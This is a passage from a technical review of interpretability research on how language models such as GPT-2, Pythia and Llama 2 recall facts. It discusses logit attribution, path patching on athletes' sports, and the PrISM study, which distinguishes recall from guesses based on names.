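Each group helped with each relation, though the smallest effects were modest. The experiment shows that the model does worse without a group, but testing whether that group would fail by itself would require removing the other three. The claim that a group is insufficient by itself is most convincing for relation heads and MLP layers, because they hardly distinguish France from other countries. It is weaker for subject and mixed heads, since some of them rank the right answer first on their own.

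The percentages can also mislead about whether the model looked up the subject. Relation heads and MLP layers supply over half of the answer's logit, but much of that raises all countries together, so it raises "France" above words like "the" more than above "Italy". The subject's share of the difference between two countries' logits would be larger. The same heads and layers may also explain some prompt bias. Relation heads favour some countries over others for every subject, so they could still push the model towards an answer such as "Canada" when the name is invented.

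### What is in the vector that a subject head reads?

Chughtai and colleagues say that subject heads read an enriched vector, and they rely on earlier work for the claim that MLP layers enriched it. Direct logit attribution does not test that claim. In the example, head 1 adds 2.0 to Singapore's logit from the position of "Ong". It would add the same amount whether an MLP layer had written "Singapore" there or the head's OV circuit linked the bare token to the country.

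Dividing the vector at "Ong" into its embedding and what earlier layers added would help to decide the matter. With the attention weight and both normalization scales fixed, the head's contribution becomes:

contribution = k · u(o) · W · (embedding + attention outputs + early MLP outputs + later MLP outputs),

where k is the attention weight divided by the two scales. "Later" here means later layers that still come before the head. The same 2.0 could arise in very different ways, as these hypothetical figures show.

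| Part of the vector at "Ong" | Enriched-subject route | Direct token route |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding of "Ong" | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Attention outputs | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Early MLP outputs | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Later MLP outputs | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Total | 2.0 | 2.0 |

A large embedding term would be good evidence for the direct token route. A large MLP term is harder to interpret because the first MLP layer may only re-encode the token, so that layer should have its own row. The attention term may contain a copy of "Thomas", or facts that MLP layers wrote at an earlier token, so a researcher would have to split it again by source.

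Direct logit attribution also credits whichever component writes the answer last. If an early MLP layer identifies Thomas Ong and a later one uses that to write "Singapore", the later layer gets all the credit. If the MLP term for Singapore hardly changes when another first name replaces "Thomas", the term probably reflects a guess from the surname.

Finally, terms can cancel. If a layer erases part of the embedding by writing its negative, the embedding term may look large even though it has little net effect. To find out what a head depends on, researchers have to change one part of its input and rerun the rest of the model, as path patching does.

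### Heads that carry the subject instead of the answer

Besides these two routes, attention may bring the subject itself to the final position, where a later MLP layer turns it into the answer. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue for this in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*. Their main experiments used GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers (numbered from 0), and 225 prompts, such as "As we all know, the capital of France is", made from 15 countries and 15 templates.

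Under the logit lens, the country's name became prominent at the final position in layer 9, and the capital overtook it in layer 10. To find the heads responsible, the researchers replaced each head's direct contribution to the final vector with its average over all the prompts. Two heads, one in layer 9 and one in layer 10, had the largest positive effects. The more either head attended to the country, the more strongly its output pointed towards the country's own name, with correlations of 0.77 and 0.90.

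The layer 9 head also did some of the conversion itself. When Lv and colleagues applied its OV circuit to the vector at the country's position, correct capitals appeared among the top five tokens. The circuit still produced some capitals (they don't report how many) from the country's raw embedding, which is the kind of link the direct token route needs.

To study the MLP layers, they approximated each layer's output at the final position as

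m ≈ b + Σ w(h) · a(h) + w(r) · r,

where a(h) are the outputs of the heads in the same layer, r is the vector that entered the layer, and b and the weights w are fitted to the data. In layer 9, the head that carries the country received a weight of 0.08, the highest in the layer, so the MLP layer amplified its output by about 8%. In layer 10, they projected b onto the plane that contains the unembedding vectors of the country and its capital. It pointed almost exactly from the country to the capital, with a cosine similarity of 0.946 (1 would be a perfect match).

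They compare this step to a function that takes "France" and returns "Paris". But b is the same for every prompt, so it can't contain the information that France goes with Paris and Japan with Tokyo. It can only favour capitals over countries in general, much as the MLP layers in Pythia-2.8B favour all answers of the right kind. The choice between Paris and Tokyo would have to come from another part of the sum, such as the output of the layer 9 head, or from whatever the approximation leaves out.

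The cosine is also weaker evidence than it looks, because about one in ten random directions in a two-dimensional plane would score at least as high.

The results in other models are mixed. The corresponding cosine was 0.66 in GPT-2 medium, 0.82 in GPT-2 large, and 0.88 and 0.77 in two layers of Llama 2 7B. But on a prompt about England, an MLP layer in Meta's OPT-1.3B moved the vector from "England" towards "not" (cosine 0.78) and hardly towards "London" (0.10).

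In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) studied how Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct answer requests for lists, such as three cities in a country or three songs by an artist. They split attention outputs by source token, much as Chughtai and colleagues did. In the middle layers, attention to the subject raised the logit of the subject's own name far more than the logits of the answers. MLP layers at the final position then raised the logits of all three answers, but by less when the final position could not attend to the subject.

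Attention to the country also raised the answers directly for cities, but there was little sign of this for songs and films. An attention output that looks like the subject's name through the logit lens may still contain facts that the lens can't decode, so the answer might already have been present. When Yan and Jia ran causal tracing on the same prompts, early MLP layers mattered at the subject and late ones mattered at the final position. They acknowledge that they could not tell whether the late layers were recalling the answer or amplifying something the model had already recalled.

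The sports prompts in Pythia-2.8B give evidence against a lookup in the MLP layers at the final position. Chughtai and colleagues replaced those layers' outputs with outputs from a prompt about another athlete, and this made little difference on average. If the layers had looked up the athlete's sport, the swap should have favoured the wrong sport. For some other relations, however, the MLP outputs did depend on the subject. The extraction events in GPT-2 XL also limit how much such a lookup could explain, because attention outputs already favoured the answer for most prompts.

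Several of the earlier interventions would not reveal that the model produces the answer at the final position.

| Intervention | Result if heads carry the subject and a late MLP layer supplies the answer | Likely misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the clean state at the last subject token | The answer returns | The state already contained the answer |
| Block late attention from the final position to the subject | The answer's score falls | The heads were extracting the answer |
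| Remove early MLP updates at the last subject token | The score falls if those layers identify the subject or re-encode its name | Those layers had written the answer |
| Give later heads an early version of the name | The answer survives if the heads can carry that version | The heads read the answer directly off the name |

The first three results look like extraction from an enriched subject, while the last would be mistaken for the direct token route. Direct logit attribution can help if the researcher calculates it for the subject's name as well as the answer. If a head mainly raises the logit of "France" and a later MLP layer raises that of "Paris" over other capitals, the result would fit the account of Lv and colleagues. Replacing that MLP layer's output with its output from a prompt about Japan would then test whether the preference for Paris depends on that layer.

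## Can an answer be traced back to a lookup? Athletes and their sports

Path patching can show which part of its input an attention head depends on. As in activation patching, researchers replace a component's output with its value from another prompt, but they let the change reach only one chosen later component. Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) used it in *Fact Finding* to trace Pythia-2.8B's answers about athletes back towards the tokens of their names.

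### Direct and total effects

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching to explain how GPT-2 small finds the missing name in sentences like the earlier one in which John gives Mary a book. The procedure takes four runs of the model. Suppose the prompt asks for the sport of Tim Duncan, who played basketball, and the replacement values come from a prompt about the baseball player George Brett:

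1. Run the model on the Duncan prompt and store the activations.
2. Run it on the Brett prompt and store those activations too.
3. Run the Duncan prompt again, but take the output of one attention head, the sender, from the Brett run. Hold all other heads at their Duncan values. Record what now arrives at the chosen receiver, which may be a later head or the unembedding.
4. Run the Duncan prompt once more with the recorded value at the receiver, and let everything after it run normally.

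If the receiver is the unembedding, the change in the answer is the sender's direct effect. Ordinary activation patching also lets the new value reach every later head and MLP layer, so it measures the total effect. Suppose "basketball" leads "baseball" by 6 logits on the clean prompt. The lead falls to 2 when the sender's new output reaches the whole model, and to 4.5 when it reaches only the unembedding. The total effect is then 4 logits and the direct effect is 1.5. The other 2.5 logits depend on later components that use the sender's output.

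Self-repair can make a head's total effect smaller than its direct effect. When Wang and colleagues removed the three heads that normally copy the missing name in GPT-2 small, the correct name's lead fell by only 5%, because other heads made up for the loss. Path patching avoids this problem by holding the other heads fixed.

In the original version of the method, the MLP layers still respond to the change in the third run. A head can therefore have a "direct" effect by carrying the subject to the final position, where an MLP layer turns it into the answer. Nanda and colleagues used a narrower version that patches only the connection from a component to the unembedding. If the normalization scale is held fixed, the result for a head is the difference between its direct logit attributions on the two prompts.

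The receiver can also be a single input to a later head. Patching only the value input changes what the head writes but not its attention weights. This avoids a weakness of the experiment in which Geva and colleagues gave later heads an early version of the name.

### 1,500 athletes and three sports

Nanda and colleagues chose athletes because a first or last name alone rarely reveals a person's sport. Each prompt began with the line "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf", followed by an unfinished line such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The example made the model more likely to answer with a sport. They used golf so that the example wouldn't favour baseball, basketball or American football, the three sports in the study.

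They started with several thousand athletes from Wikidata and kept the 1,500 for whom Pythia-2.8B gave the correct sport a probability above 50%. Pythia-2.8B was the smallest model that could do this for a large number of athletes.

An athlete can pass the filter even if the model never learned their sport. The Google DeepMind team point out that guessing a sport at random for 1,000 unknown athletes would give about 333 correct answers. They set the 50% threshold to reduce the number of lucky guesses that pass, since a guess must also be confident, but a confident, correct guess based on the name would still pass.

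Such guesses could affect the results in either direction. If the model guessed from a single part of the name, the sport should be readable from the name's tokens before any lookup, which would make the direct token route look more important. But if the MLP layers produced a lucky guess, it would look just like a recalled fact.

### Backwards from the answer

The team first replaced the output of each head and MLP layer at the final position with its value from a prompt about an athlete in another sport. They let each change reach only the unembedding and measured the difference between the logits of the two sports. Only a few components had much effect.

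Several of these were attention heads. Because the patch bypassed all later layers, these heads must raise the right sport's logit (or lower the wrong one's) without an MLP layer converting their output. In Lv and colleagues' account, by contrast, late MLP layers turn the name of a country into its capital. In Pythia-2.8B, MLP layers at the final position do some further processing after the heads have written the sport.

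The six heads with the largest direct effects mostly attended to the last name token. When they didn't, they usually attended to the start of the text or the line break, where heads often attend when there is nothing to extract. Of the six, one in layer 19 was consistently important only for baseball players, and one in layer 22 only for basketball players and some baseball players.

To find out what these heads read, the team patched each earlier component at the last name token, but only along the path through a given head's OV circuit. For five of the six heads, much of the effect came from the sixth and most important one, L16H20 (head 20 in layer 16). At the final position, L16H20 reads the last name token and raises the sport's logit. It also acts at the last name token, where it typically attends to that same token and writes the sport back into the residual stream for the later heads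 to read.

L16H20's value input depended largely on the outputs of earlier MLP layers at the last name token, especially layers 8, 11 and 13. A few earlier heads also contributed, but they too attended from that token to itself. If the route from the token were purely direct, most of the useful input should have come from the token's embedding.

This is still not proof of a lookup, because an MLP layer could be responding to the surname alone. The team therefore condensed the end of the process into a formula that they could apply to earlier layers. The formula is a linear probe, which reads a property off a vector by taking weighted sums of its numbers:

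score(sport) = u(sport) · W · (x − x̄).

Here x is the vector at the last token of the name, x̄ is its average over the athletes, W is the OV circuit of L16H20, and u(sport) is the sport's row of the unembedding matrix. The probe's answer is the sport with the highest score.

The full model was right about all the athletes, because the filter had removed the ones it got wrong. When the probe replaced everything from layer 16 onwards, it was right for 98% of them. Some of its errors probably arose because L16H20 sometimes attends to an earlier token of the name. The team suspect that four tokens of a five-token name can be enough to identify an athlete.

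Researchers usually train probes on examples, so a probe may learn associations that the model doesn't use. This probe comes entirely from the model's weights. It also reads a single position, with no attention weights that vary from name to name. In theory, attention that depends on the name can produce answers that no sum of fixed scores can, but the 98% result shows that the last step doesn't need such attention.

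### Forwards from the name

When the team applied the probe to earlier layers, its accuracy was already about 90% by layer 6 and had largely levelled off by about layer 8. They think MLP layers 8, 11 and 13 mainly amplify a representation of the sport that earlier layers have already written.

Next, they removed everything before the name, including the golf example, leaving only a start-of-text marker. The probe became slightly less accurate but could still read the right sport. The prompt's wording can't explain this, because the word "sport" no longer appeared in the input. The model evidently writes the sport at the last name token whether or not the prompt mentions sports, as the enriched-subject route predicts.

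The team then replaced the output of every attention layer from layer 2 onwards with its average, which reduced accuracy only slightly. Removing attention in layer 0 or layer 1 reduced accuracy severely. Attention in the first two layers therefore seems to bring information about the rest of the name to the name's final token, after which the MLP layers can find the sport without more information from other positions.

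The damage from removing early attention also suggests that the last token alone is rarely enough. Removing early attention is close to stopping "Ong" from attending to "Thomas", a test that Geva and colleagues didn't run. However, removing a whole attention layer may cause other damage, so blocking only that connection would be more convincing.

The table shows how accuracy changed as the team combined these simplifications. Guessing randomly among the three sports would be right about a third of the time.

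| What remains of the model | Where the probe reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Everything before layer 16, with the full prompt | Input to layer 16 | 98% |
| The same | After layer 6 | about 90% |
| Name only, no attention from layer 2 onwards | After layer 15 | 94% |
| The same | After layer 6 | 85% |
| The same, also without MLP layer 1 | After layer 15 | 90% |
| The same | After layer 6 | 81% |

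The 85% figure relies on just five MLP layers, 2 to 6, to turn the collected name into a sport. The team say they could have ended at almost any layer from 4 to 15, because accuracy improved fairly continuously, but the gains became smaller after about layer 5.

They simplified the model further for athletes whose first name and surname are each a single token. In Pythia, the attention and MLP parts of a layer work in parallel, so MLP layer 0 receives only the token's own embedding and amounts to a second embedding table. The team removed MLP layer 1 and fixed the attention weights in layers 0 and 1. The vector that enters layer 2 at the surname then becomes

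x = f(first name) + g(surname) + b,

where f and g are tables with one vector for each token, and b is a constant that comes from the start marker. The surname's vector is its embedding plus the output of MLP layer 0. The first name's vector contains the same kinds of information after the attention heads have moved it to the surname's position. Fixing the attention weights cost little accuracy beyond what removing MLP layer 1 had already cost. On a filtered set of these athletes, the remaining model (the sum x, five MLP layers and the probe) gave the right sport for 86%.

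### Why the name's tokens are not enough

The vector x contains both parts of the name before MLP layers 2 to 6 have processed them. If the direct token route explained the model's answers, a head should be able to read the sport from x. But x is a sum, so the limit on additive scores applies to any linear reading of it.

To measure how much information x contains about an athlete's sport, the Google DeepMind team trained new probes on 80% of the two-token names and tested them on the remaining 20%. The probe for x was right about 50% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Accuracy then rose fairly smoothly through the MLP layers, with a jump between layers 4 and 5.

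The probe would reach 50% accuracy if it could identify the sport from a quarter of the names and guessed at random among the three sports for the rest, since 0.25 + 0.75/3 = 0.5. The team suspect that some names contain a token that hardly any other athlete's name has. For those athletes, the model could still get the sport directly from the token, perhaps alongside a lookup.

The test on unseen names may understate what attention heads can do. A head might link "Zito" to baseball because it learned about Barry Zito during training, but a probe trained on other athletes can't learn this link. The probe built from L16H20's weights includes whatever associations the head has learned, and its accuracy also rose as the team included more MLP layers. However, L16H20 normally reads vectors from layer 16 and might misread earlier ones. The two probes are unlikely to fail for the same reason, so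 their results are more persuasive together than either is alone.

For these prompts, this is the strongest published case against a purely direct token route. Many earlier experiments damaged part of the model and inferred the route from the resulting loss, but the intervention might also have damaged something else. Here, the researchers could usually still read the right sport after removing most of the model, as long as they kept the early MLP layers. Before those layers, the sport was hard to read even though both parts of the name were present. Path patching also showed that the full model's answers depend on L16H20 and the MLP outputs it reads, which is evidence that the sport is used as well as present.

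Athletes are also a favourable case for finding a lookup. Nanda and colleagues chose them because their names reveal little about their sport. A name often suggests a nationality, so the result for Tim Duncan's sport is weak evidence of how a model finds Thomas Ong's citizenship. All the evidence comes from three sports in one model, and the team's view that other facts about named entities work similarly is an extrapolation.

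### How do the MLP layers find the sport?

The team also tried to explain how neurons in MLP layers 2 to 6 perform the lookup. They say they "mostly failed", though they rejected two simple explanations.

One was *single-step detokenization*, where detokenization means combining several tokens into a representation of the thing they name. On this hypothesis, individual neurons detect certain combinations of first name and surname, and each writes every known fact about the people it detects. A neuron that responds to both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would also respond to Tim Jordan, but many neurons with different sets of athletes could average out such errors. Because the neurons would work independently, a single MLP layer could perform the whole lookup.

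Three experiments contradicted this. When the team blocked the connections between pairs of MLP layers, performance fell, especially for connections from layer 2. The later layers evidently use the output of earlier ones. (One exception would be if layer 2 changed every name in the same fixed way, and later layers merely expected that change.)

In another test, the team removed neurons one at a time and measured the effect on nine facts about Michael Jordan. If the same neurons supplied every fact, a neuron that mattered for one should have mattered for the others. But the effects on different facts had very low correlations, except for a moderate one between the year he entered the NBA draft and the year of an Olympic appearance, perhaps because both answers are years.

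The third experiment tested whether the neurons that write to L16H20 combine the names themselves. For a neuron with activation a, the team calculated what they call the non-linear excess:

N = a(Michael Jordan) − a(other Jordans) − a(other Michaels) + a(other names).

The last three terms are averages over many combinations of names. A neuron that responds only to "Michael" and "Jordan" together gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. A neuron whose activation rises by 1 for each name gives 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. The excess is also zero if the surname alone determines the activation.

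The team compared N before and after each neuron's non-linear function to tell whether the neuron had combined the names itself or received a combination that earlier neurons had made. Neurons that combined the names themselves and wrote directly to L16H20 accounted for a median of only 23% of the excess in the probe's output. The team acknowledge that the calculation involved several subjective choices, but they got similar results when they varied these choices.

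The other explanation was *hash and lookup*, in which the early MLP layers would scramble each name into a vector unlike that of any other name, even one with the same surname. Later layers would then link these vectors to sports. In the strict version of this explanation, the first stage processes known and unknown names the same way and contains no information about sports.

The smooth rise in probe accuracy rules out the strict form of the hypothesis, since probes should not have been able to read the sport until the lookup began. MLP outputs were also larger for real athletes' names than for new combinations of the same first names and surnames. A model that responded to each part of a name separately would not show this difference, so it is some evidence that the tested model had stored particular combinations.

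A weaker version may still be right. The Google DeepMind team measured how far each layer's output departs from a sum of contributions from each part of the name. They compared the average output for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan with the average for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan, which would be identical if the output were such a sum. On a scale where 100% means the swapped names are no closer to the originals than arbitrary unknown names, most MLP layers scored 60% to 70%. The residual stream, which keeps the earlier vectors, rose from about 30% after layer 2 to 50% after layer 6.

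The team also found a neuron in layer 5 that helps identify baseball players. It is more active for a random baseball player than for a random athlete from another sport about 89% of the time. Replacing its output with its average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. The neuron partly amplifies information that earlier layers wrote, but it still separated the groups 83% of the time after the team removed the directions most closely tied to that information. It also responds to "External" in Wikipedia's "External Links", so it isn't a pure baseball detector.

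One experiment seemed to show that this neuron uses information unique to each athlete. The team removed from each athlete's vector everything that a combination of the other athletes' vectors could reproduce, and the neuron still scored about 60%, against 50% by chance. They later realised that this procedure can leave some general information about baseball in place, because each vector contains a lot of noise. The result therefore doesn't show whether the neuron helps look up the sport or just amplifies information about it that earlier layers had already written.

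Nanda and colleagues suggest treating the early MLP layers as a "multi-token embedding". Just as the embedding matrix assigns a vector to each token, these layers assign a vector to each familiar name, and later attention heads extract attributes from it. They suspect there may be no simpler mechanism to find, because knowing Tim Duncan's sport doesn't help to work out George Brett's. Their failure to explain the neurons doesn't weaken the evidence about the route the information takes, which depends only on what enters and leaves the layers. But without that explanation, nobody can yet identify the stored record of one athlete and check that it isn't partly a generalization from similar names.

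Researchers have built MLP layers by hand that store facts in a form a transformer can use. *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) combined such layers with a one-layer transformer that recalled more than 99% of the facts in a synthetic task. The experiment required changes to the transformer, including removing residual connections and limiting what attention could learn, to stop it from bypassing the MLP layer or storing the facts in its attention weights. *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for building the layers without any training, but lists how pretrained language models store facts as an open question.

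## Do the interventions look different when the model guesses from the name?

Nanda and colleagues chose their prompts to minimize guesses from names. Saynova and colleagues collected guesses so that they could run causal tracing and attention knockout on them separately from recalled facts, in GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B. Recalled facts behaved much as earlier work had described, but guesses did not, and one of the results for names is still hard to explain.

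### How PrISM sorts the prompts

Each PrISM dataset is built for one model, because one model may have memorized a fact that another has to guess. The factual prompts cover seven relations: place of birth, place of death, citizenship, field of work, country of origin, place of formation and "is the capital of". Every relation has at least five paraphrases, such as "is a citizen of" and "holds a citizenship of". Saynova and colleagues call a prediction confident if it is among the model's top three for at least five paraphrases. For Thomas Ong, "Singapore" was among GPT-2 XL's top three for all seven citizenship paraphrases.

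Three filters then look for cues that could have produced the prediction without any knowledge of the subject:

- The overlap filter flags a prediction that repeats part of the subject, such as "Sal" for the invented capital "San Salcos".
- The name filter inserts the subject into "[X] is a common name in the following country:" (or "city") and flags the prediction if it is among the top ten answers.
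- The prompt filter replaces the subject with a word such as "He", "She" or "It" and flags the prediction if it is still among the top ten.

| Class | Subjects | Requirement for the prediction | Prompts for GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic text | Subjects of Wikipedia articles | The next word in the article is not a name or number | 1,000 |
| Guesswork | Real, with a page-view score of at most 1,000 | Right type of answer, but in the top three for only one paraphrase | 3,282 |
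| Heuristics | Invented | Confident, and exactly one filter flags it | 8,352 |
| Exact recall | Real, with a page-view score of at least 1,000 | Confident and correct, and no filter flags it | 1,322 |

Half of the invented people have names from a generator for fantasy games. The other half have German, Korean, Russian, French or Japanese names. Wikidata lists nobody with any of these names, so a confident answer about one of them can't be a recalled fact.

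The invented subjects also show how much the filters miss. GPT-2 XL made 1,771 confident predictions about them that no filter flagged. More than half were about capitals, where the name filter doesn't apply, but 790 were about birthplaces and citizenship, such as "Quebec" for "Adolphe Trudeau". Some similar guesses about well-known real people have probably ended up in the exact recall class. Thomas Ong is in that class because his page-view score is 1,418 and the name filter found no link between his name and Singapore. Recall is therefore the more likely explanation for his case, but a filter that missed the link between "Trudeau" and Quebec could also have missed one between "Ong" and Singapore.

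### How much of the earlier evidence was recall?

Saynova and colleagues applied the same checks to the 1,209 CounterFact prompts used in the original knockout experiments. The filters flagged 510 of them: 335 for prompt bias, 155 for name bias and 20 for both. Of the rest, about 478 had subjects with a page-view score above 1,000, so only about 40% of the prompts looked like recall. Some of these may still be unconfident guesses, because CounterFact has only one prompt per fact, so consistency can't be checked. Eight prompts contained a "not" that reversed their meaning. For example, GPT-2 XL was marked correct for answering "medicine" after "The expertise of medical association is not in the field of".

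The 510 flagged answers don't show that the model guessed. The name filter applied to 205 of the prompts, and Saynova and colleagues report that it flagged 92.5% of these (their counts, 155 plus 20, give 85%). Because the filter flags nearly everyone, a flag provides little information about any one person. Most people have names that are common in their own country, and language models have learned these patterns well. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (Dasanaike, 2026) found that models could infer the self-reported race of voters in Florida and North Carolina with up to 84.7% accuracy. A model could therefore use the name as a cue for most people, even if it doesn't need to.

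The name filter can also misclassify a learned fact as a guess from the name. It uses the full name, so a model may list the right country for a famous person because it has learned that fact about them. Poerner and colleagues used a stricter filter on BERT that reduced this risk by testing each part of the name separately.

The prompt filter has a similar weakness. If a relation has only a few common answers, as with sports, the ten most likely continuations of "He plays the sport of" may include the correct sport for almost any athlete. Saynova and colleagues acknowledge that their filters show only that the model could have used a heuristic.

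They also measured how far the answer's probability falls when noise hides the subject, which is closer to measuring actual use. The probability rose for 22 of the 1,209 prompts, 18 of which the prompt filter had flagged, and fell by less than 40% for another 37. In the remaining 95%, it fell by at least 40%, so the subject clearly mattered for most of the 355 prompts with a prompt-bias flag. The flags are still somewhat informative, since the correlation between prompt bias and the relative fall in probability was −0.41. But noise removes the name along with everything else about the subject, so this check can't distinguish recall from a guess based on the name.

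### Causal tracing, class by class

The original tracing experiments averaged effects measured in probability, which gives confident predictions more weight. Saynova and colleagues divided each indirect effect by the size of the total effect:

NIE(i, ℓ) = [P*(o; i, ℓ) − P*(o)] / |P(o) − P*(o)|.

Suppose the clean, noisy and restored probabilities, P(o), P*(o) and P*(o; i, ℓ), are 0.80, 0.10 and 0.45 for one prompt, and 0.05, 0.03 and 0.032 for another. The plain indirect effects are 0.35 and 0.002, so their average depends almost entirely on the first prompt. The normalized effects are 50% and 10%.

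Normalization also causes problems when the subject hardly matters. A tiny total effect can produce a very large ratio, so Saynova and colleagues limited the values to between −1 and 1. The sign can also be misleading. If noise raises the answer's probability from 0.05 to 0.07 and a restored state brings it back to 0.05, the normalized effect is −100%, even though the state fully restored the clean result. Averages over prompts with prompt bias may therefore mix positive and negative values that mean much the same thing.

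In GPT-2 XL, only exact recall produced a clear peak in the middle MLP layers at the last subject token. No position stood out for heuristics, although the last subject token mattered more than it did for generic text. The largest effects for guesswork and generic text came from late layers at the final position, where exact recall had a much smaller peak. Results for the two Llama 2 models supported the same conclusions.

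This supports the account by Meng and colleagues. Confident predictions about invented subjects don't reproduce the original peak, which MLP layers could in principle have produced by guessing from names. The comparison would be stronger if the heuristics class contained only guesses from names, because an answer that doesn't depend on the subject can't produce a peak there anyway. When Saynova and colleagues separated name bias from prompt bias, the final position mattered more, relative to the last subject token, for prompt bias.

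They also traced a mixture of 330 recall prompts, 340 heuristics prompts and 330 guesswork prompts. The familiar peak returned, although two thirds of the mixture came from classes that don't show it clearly. Normalization weakened the peak but didn't remove it. We would expect this from an average. For example, if restoring the middle MLP layers recovers 50% of the lost probability for recall prompts and 10% for the other prompts, the mixture averages about 23%, which still stands out if other positions average 10%. Saynova and colleagues argue that an average peak can't show that most of the prompts behind it involve recall. They don't claim that the original results came from such a mixture.

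Some of the contrast between recall and the other classes, however, may reflect the probability the model gave its answers rather than where the answers came from. For the main results, Saynova and colleagues used the 1,000 prompts with the highest predicted probabilities in each class, which is about three quarters of the recall prompts but only an eighth of the heuristics prompts. When they used low-probability prompts instead, the final position became more important. Matching the classes by probability would help to settle this.

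### Can the trace of one prompt reveal a guess?

Averages can differ clearly even when individual prompts overlap, so Saynova and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict a prompt's class from its tracing results. Its input was the effects across all layers at the first subject token, the last subject token and the final position. It was right for about 72% of test prompts for GPT-2 XL, 78% for Llama 2 7B and 74% for Llama 2 13B, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

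Generic text was the easiest class to recognize. For GPT-2 XL, the test prompts from the other classes produced these results:

| True class (250 prompts each) | Classified as recall | As heuristics | As guesswork | As generic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | 180 | 52 | 15 | 3 |
| Heuristics | 28 | 184 | 29 | 9 |
| Guesswork | 15 | 51 | 138 | 46 |

The network misclassified about one in five recall prompts as heuristic and about one in nine heuristic prompts as recall. Its accuracy is well above chance but too low to decide a single case such as Thomas Ong's.

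Even these figures may overstate how well tracing detects recall. All the heuristics prompts have invented subjects and all the recall prompts have well-known ones, so the network may have learned to tell familiar names from unfamiliar ones. The 1,322 recall prompts for GPT-2 XL also come from only 191 facts. Unless the split kept paraphrases of a fact together, most of the test facts will also be in the network's training data. A harder test would use two groups of real people whose country the model gets right, one with names that suggest that country and the other with names that suggest a different one.

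### Attention knockout, class by class

Saynova and colleagues repeated the knockout experiment in GPT-2 XL with the same nine-layer windows. The table gives the approximate largest fall in the answer's probability.

| Class | Final position cannot attend to the subject | Final position cannot attend to the other words |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | 80% | 15% |
| Guesswork | 40% | 50% |
| Heuristics | almost none | 20% |
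| Generic text | 7% | 50% |

(For heuristics, the paper attributes the 20% to "non-relation" positions. This seems to be a slip for "non-subject", because the same passage says that blocking the subject causes no fall.)

The original figure of 60% for the subject lies between the figures for recall and guesswork, and Saynova and colleagues suggest that it averages over the two. The model's answers to their recall prompts depend more on the subject, and less on the rest of the wording, than its answers to the CounterFact prompts did.

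General disruption from blocking the first position seems unlikely to account for much of the 80% fall for recall. Nearly all the prompts begin with the subject, so blocking the subject usually blocks the first position too. The generic sentences, a control the original experiment lacked, also begin with their subjects, and they lost only 7%.

The near-zero result for heuristics combines two opposite effects. For prompt-bias prompts, blocking the subject clearly raised the answer's probability. This makes sense if an unfamiliar name such as "Balo Windhair" makes the model slightly less likely to answer "Canada", the answer that the rest of the prompt favours. For name-bias prompts, blocking the subject slightly lowered the probability.

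The answers also seemed to emerge in a different place. For heuristics, the answer was often the top token in MLP outputs at the final position. Extraction rates were higher than for the other classes, with a plot scale that runs to 90% rather than 35%. Saynova and colleagues infer that these MLP layers produce the prediction from the latest token and some earlier information. They found similar extraction rates for name bias and prompt bias.

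### Why does blocking the name matter so little?

If GPT-2 XL answers "Japan" because "Hirashima Hideyoshi" looks Japanese, information about the name has to reach the final position. Late attention heads could read either the name itself or a guess that MLP layers wrote at the name's position. In both cases, blocking late attention to the name should cause a large fall, so the slight fall fits neither route in its simple form.

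Saynova and colleagues reason that the model has learned nothing about an invented subject, so the MLP layers at its position contribute little. That explains why the results don't resemble recall, but not how the model uses the name's form. They say the small effects need deeper analysis. The explanations that follow are inferences that nobody has tested on these prompts.

One explanation is that the answer depends mostly on the wording of the prompt and little on the name. This fits the prompt-bias cases, but the way the dataset was built counts against it for name bias. PrISM keeps a heuristic case only if exactly one filter flags it, so in the name-bias cases the answer was among the top three with the name but not among the top ten when "He" or "She" replaced it. The name must have raised the answer relative to its competitors. A small increase in probability might still have been enough,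 because many continuations of a sentence about an unknown person have similar, low probabilities.

Redundancy is another possible explanation. Heads outside the nine-layer window can still read the name, and many of them might respond to a cue such as "Hideyoshi", since many heads hold associations of this kind. But even if the name's effect is spread evenly across layers, blocking nine of them can still matter. Suppose the name adds 3 to the logit for "Japan", spread evenly over 27 layers. Blocking nine layers would then remove 1 logit. If "Japan" has a low probability, that cuts it by about 63%, since e^−1 ≈ 0.37. If "Japan" starts at 90%, the same loss lowers it to about 77%, a relative fall of only 15%. Redundancy therefore works as an explanation only if the answers were very probable to begin with, the name's total contribution was small, or self-repair made up for the loss.

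The information could also reach the final position through other words. In the early layers, the positions of "citizen" or "of" may take in some information that the name is Japanese. The final position would then not have to read from the name itself in later layers, which would explain why no late window at the subject is critical. The 20% fall from blocking the other words is compatible with this, though those words also carry the relation.

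*Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) studies a simpler task, in which Qwen3-8B-Base repeats names such as "Einstein" and "Emily Dickinson". In one condition, the researchers block such detours by stopping the surrounding words from attending to the name. They discard examples in which this alone makes the model produce a wrong name or malformed text. Because the task is copying, the results can't show what happens to a guess about nationality. But using the same block on the Hideyoshi prompt would show whether other words had carried the cue.

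Averaging may also hide part of the effect. An answer's probability can't fall by more than 100%, but it can rise by much more than that. If one answer's probability rises from 1% to 3%, that 200% increase cancels out two answers whose probabilities fall to zero. A small average fall could therefore include many guesses that depend heavily on the name. The distribution of changes across prompts would show whether this happened.

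Some guesses from names may also have been classed as guesswork, because Saynova and colleagues did not apply their filters to that class. Their guesswork examples for Llama 2 7B include "France" for Jean Trembley (the correct answer is Geneva), which the model could easily have based on his French name. In GPT-2 XL, blocking the subject caused a 40% drop on guesswork prompts, so real but obscure names seem to matter there. It is therefore much too broad to say that guesses from names don't need the name, though the puzzle remains for invented names.

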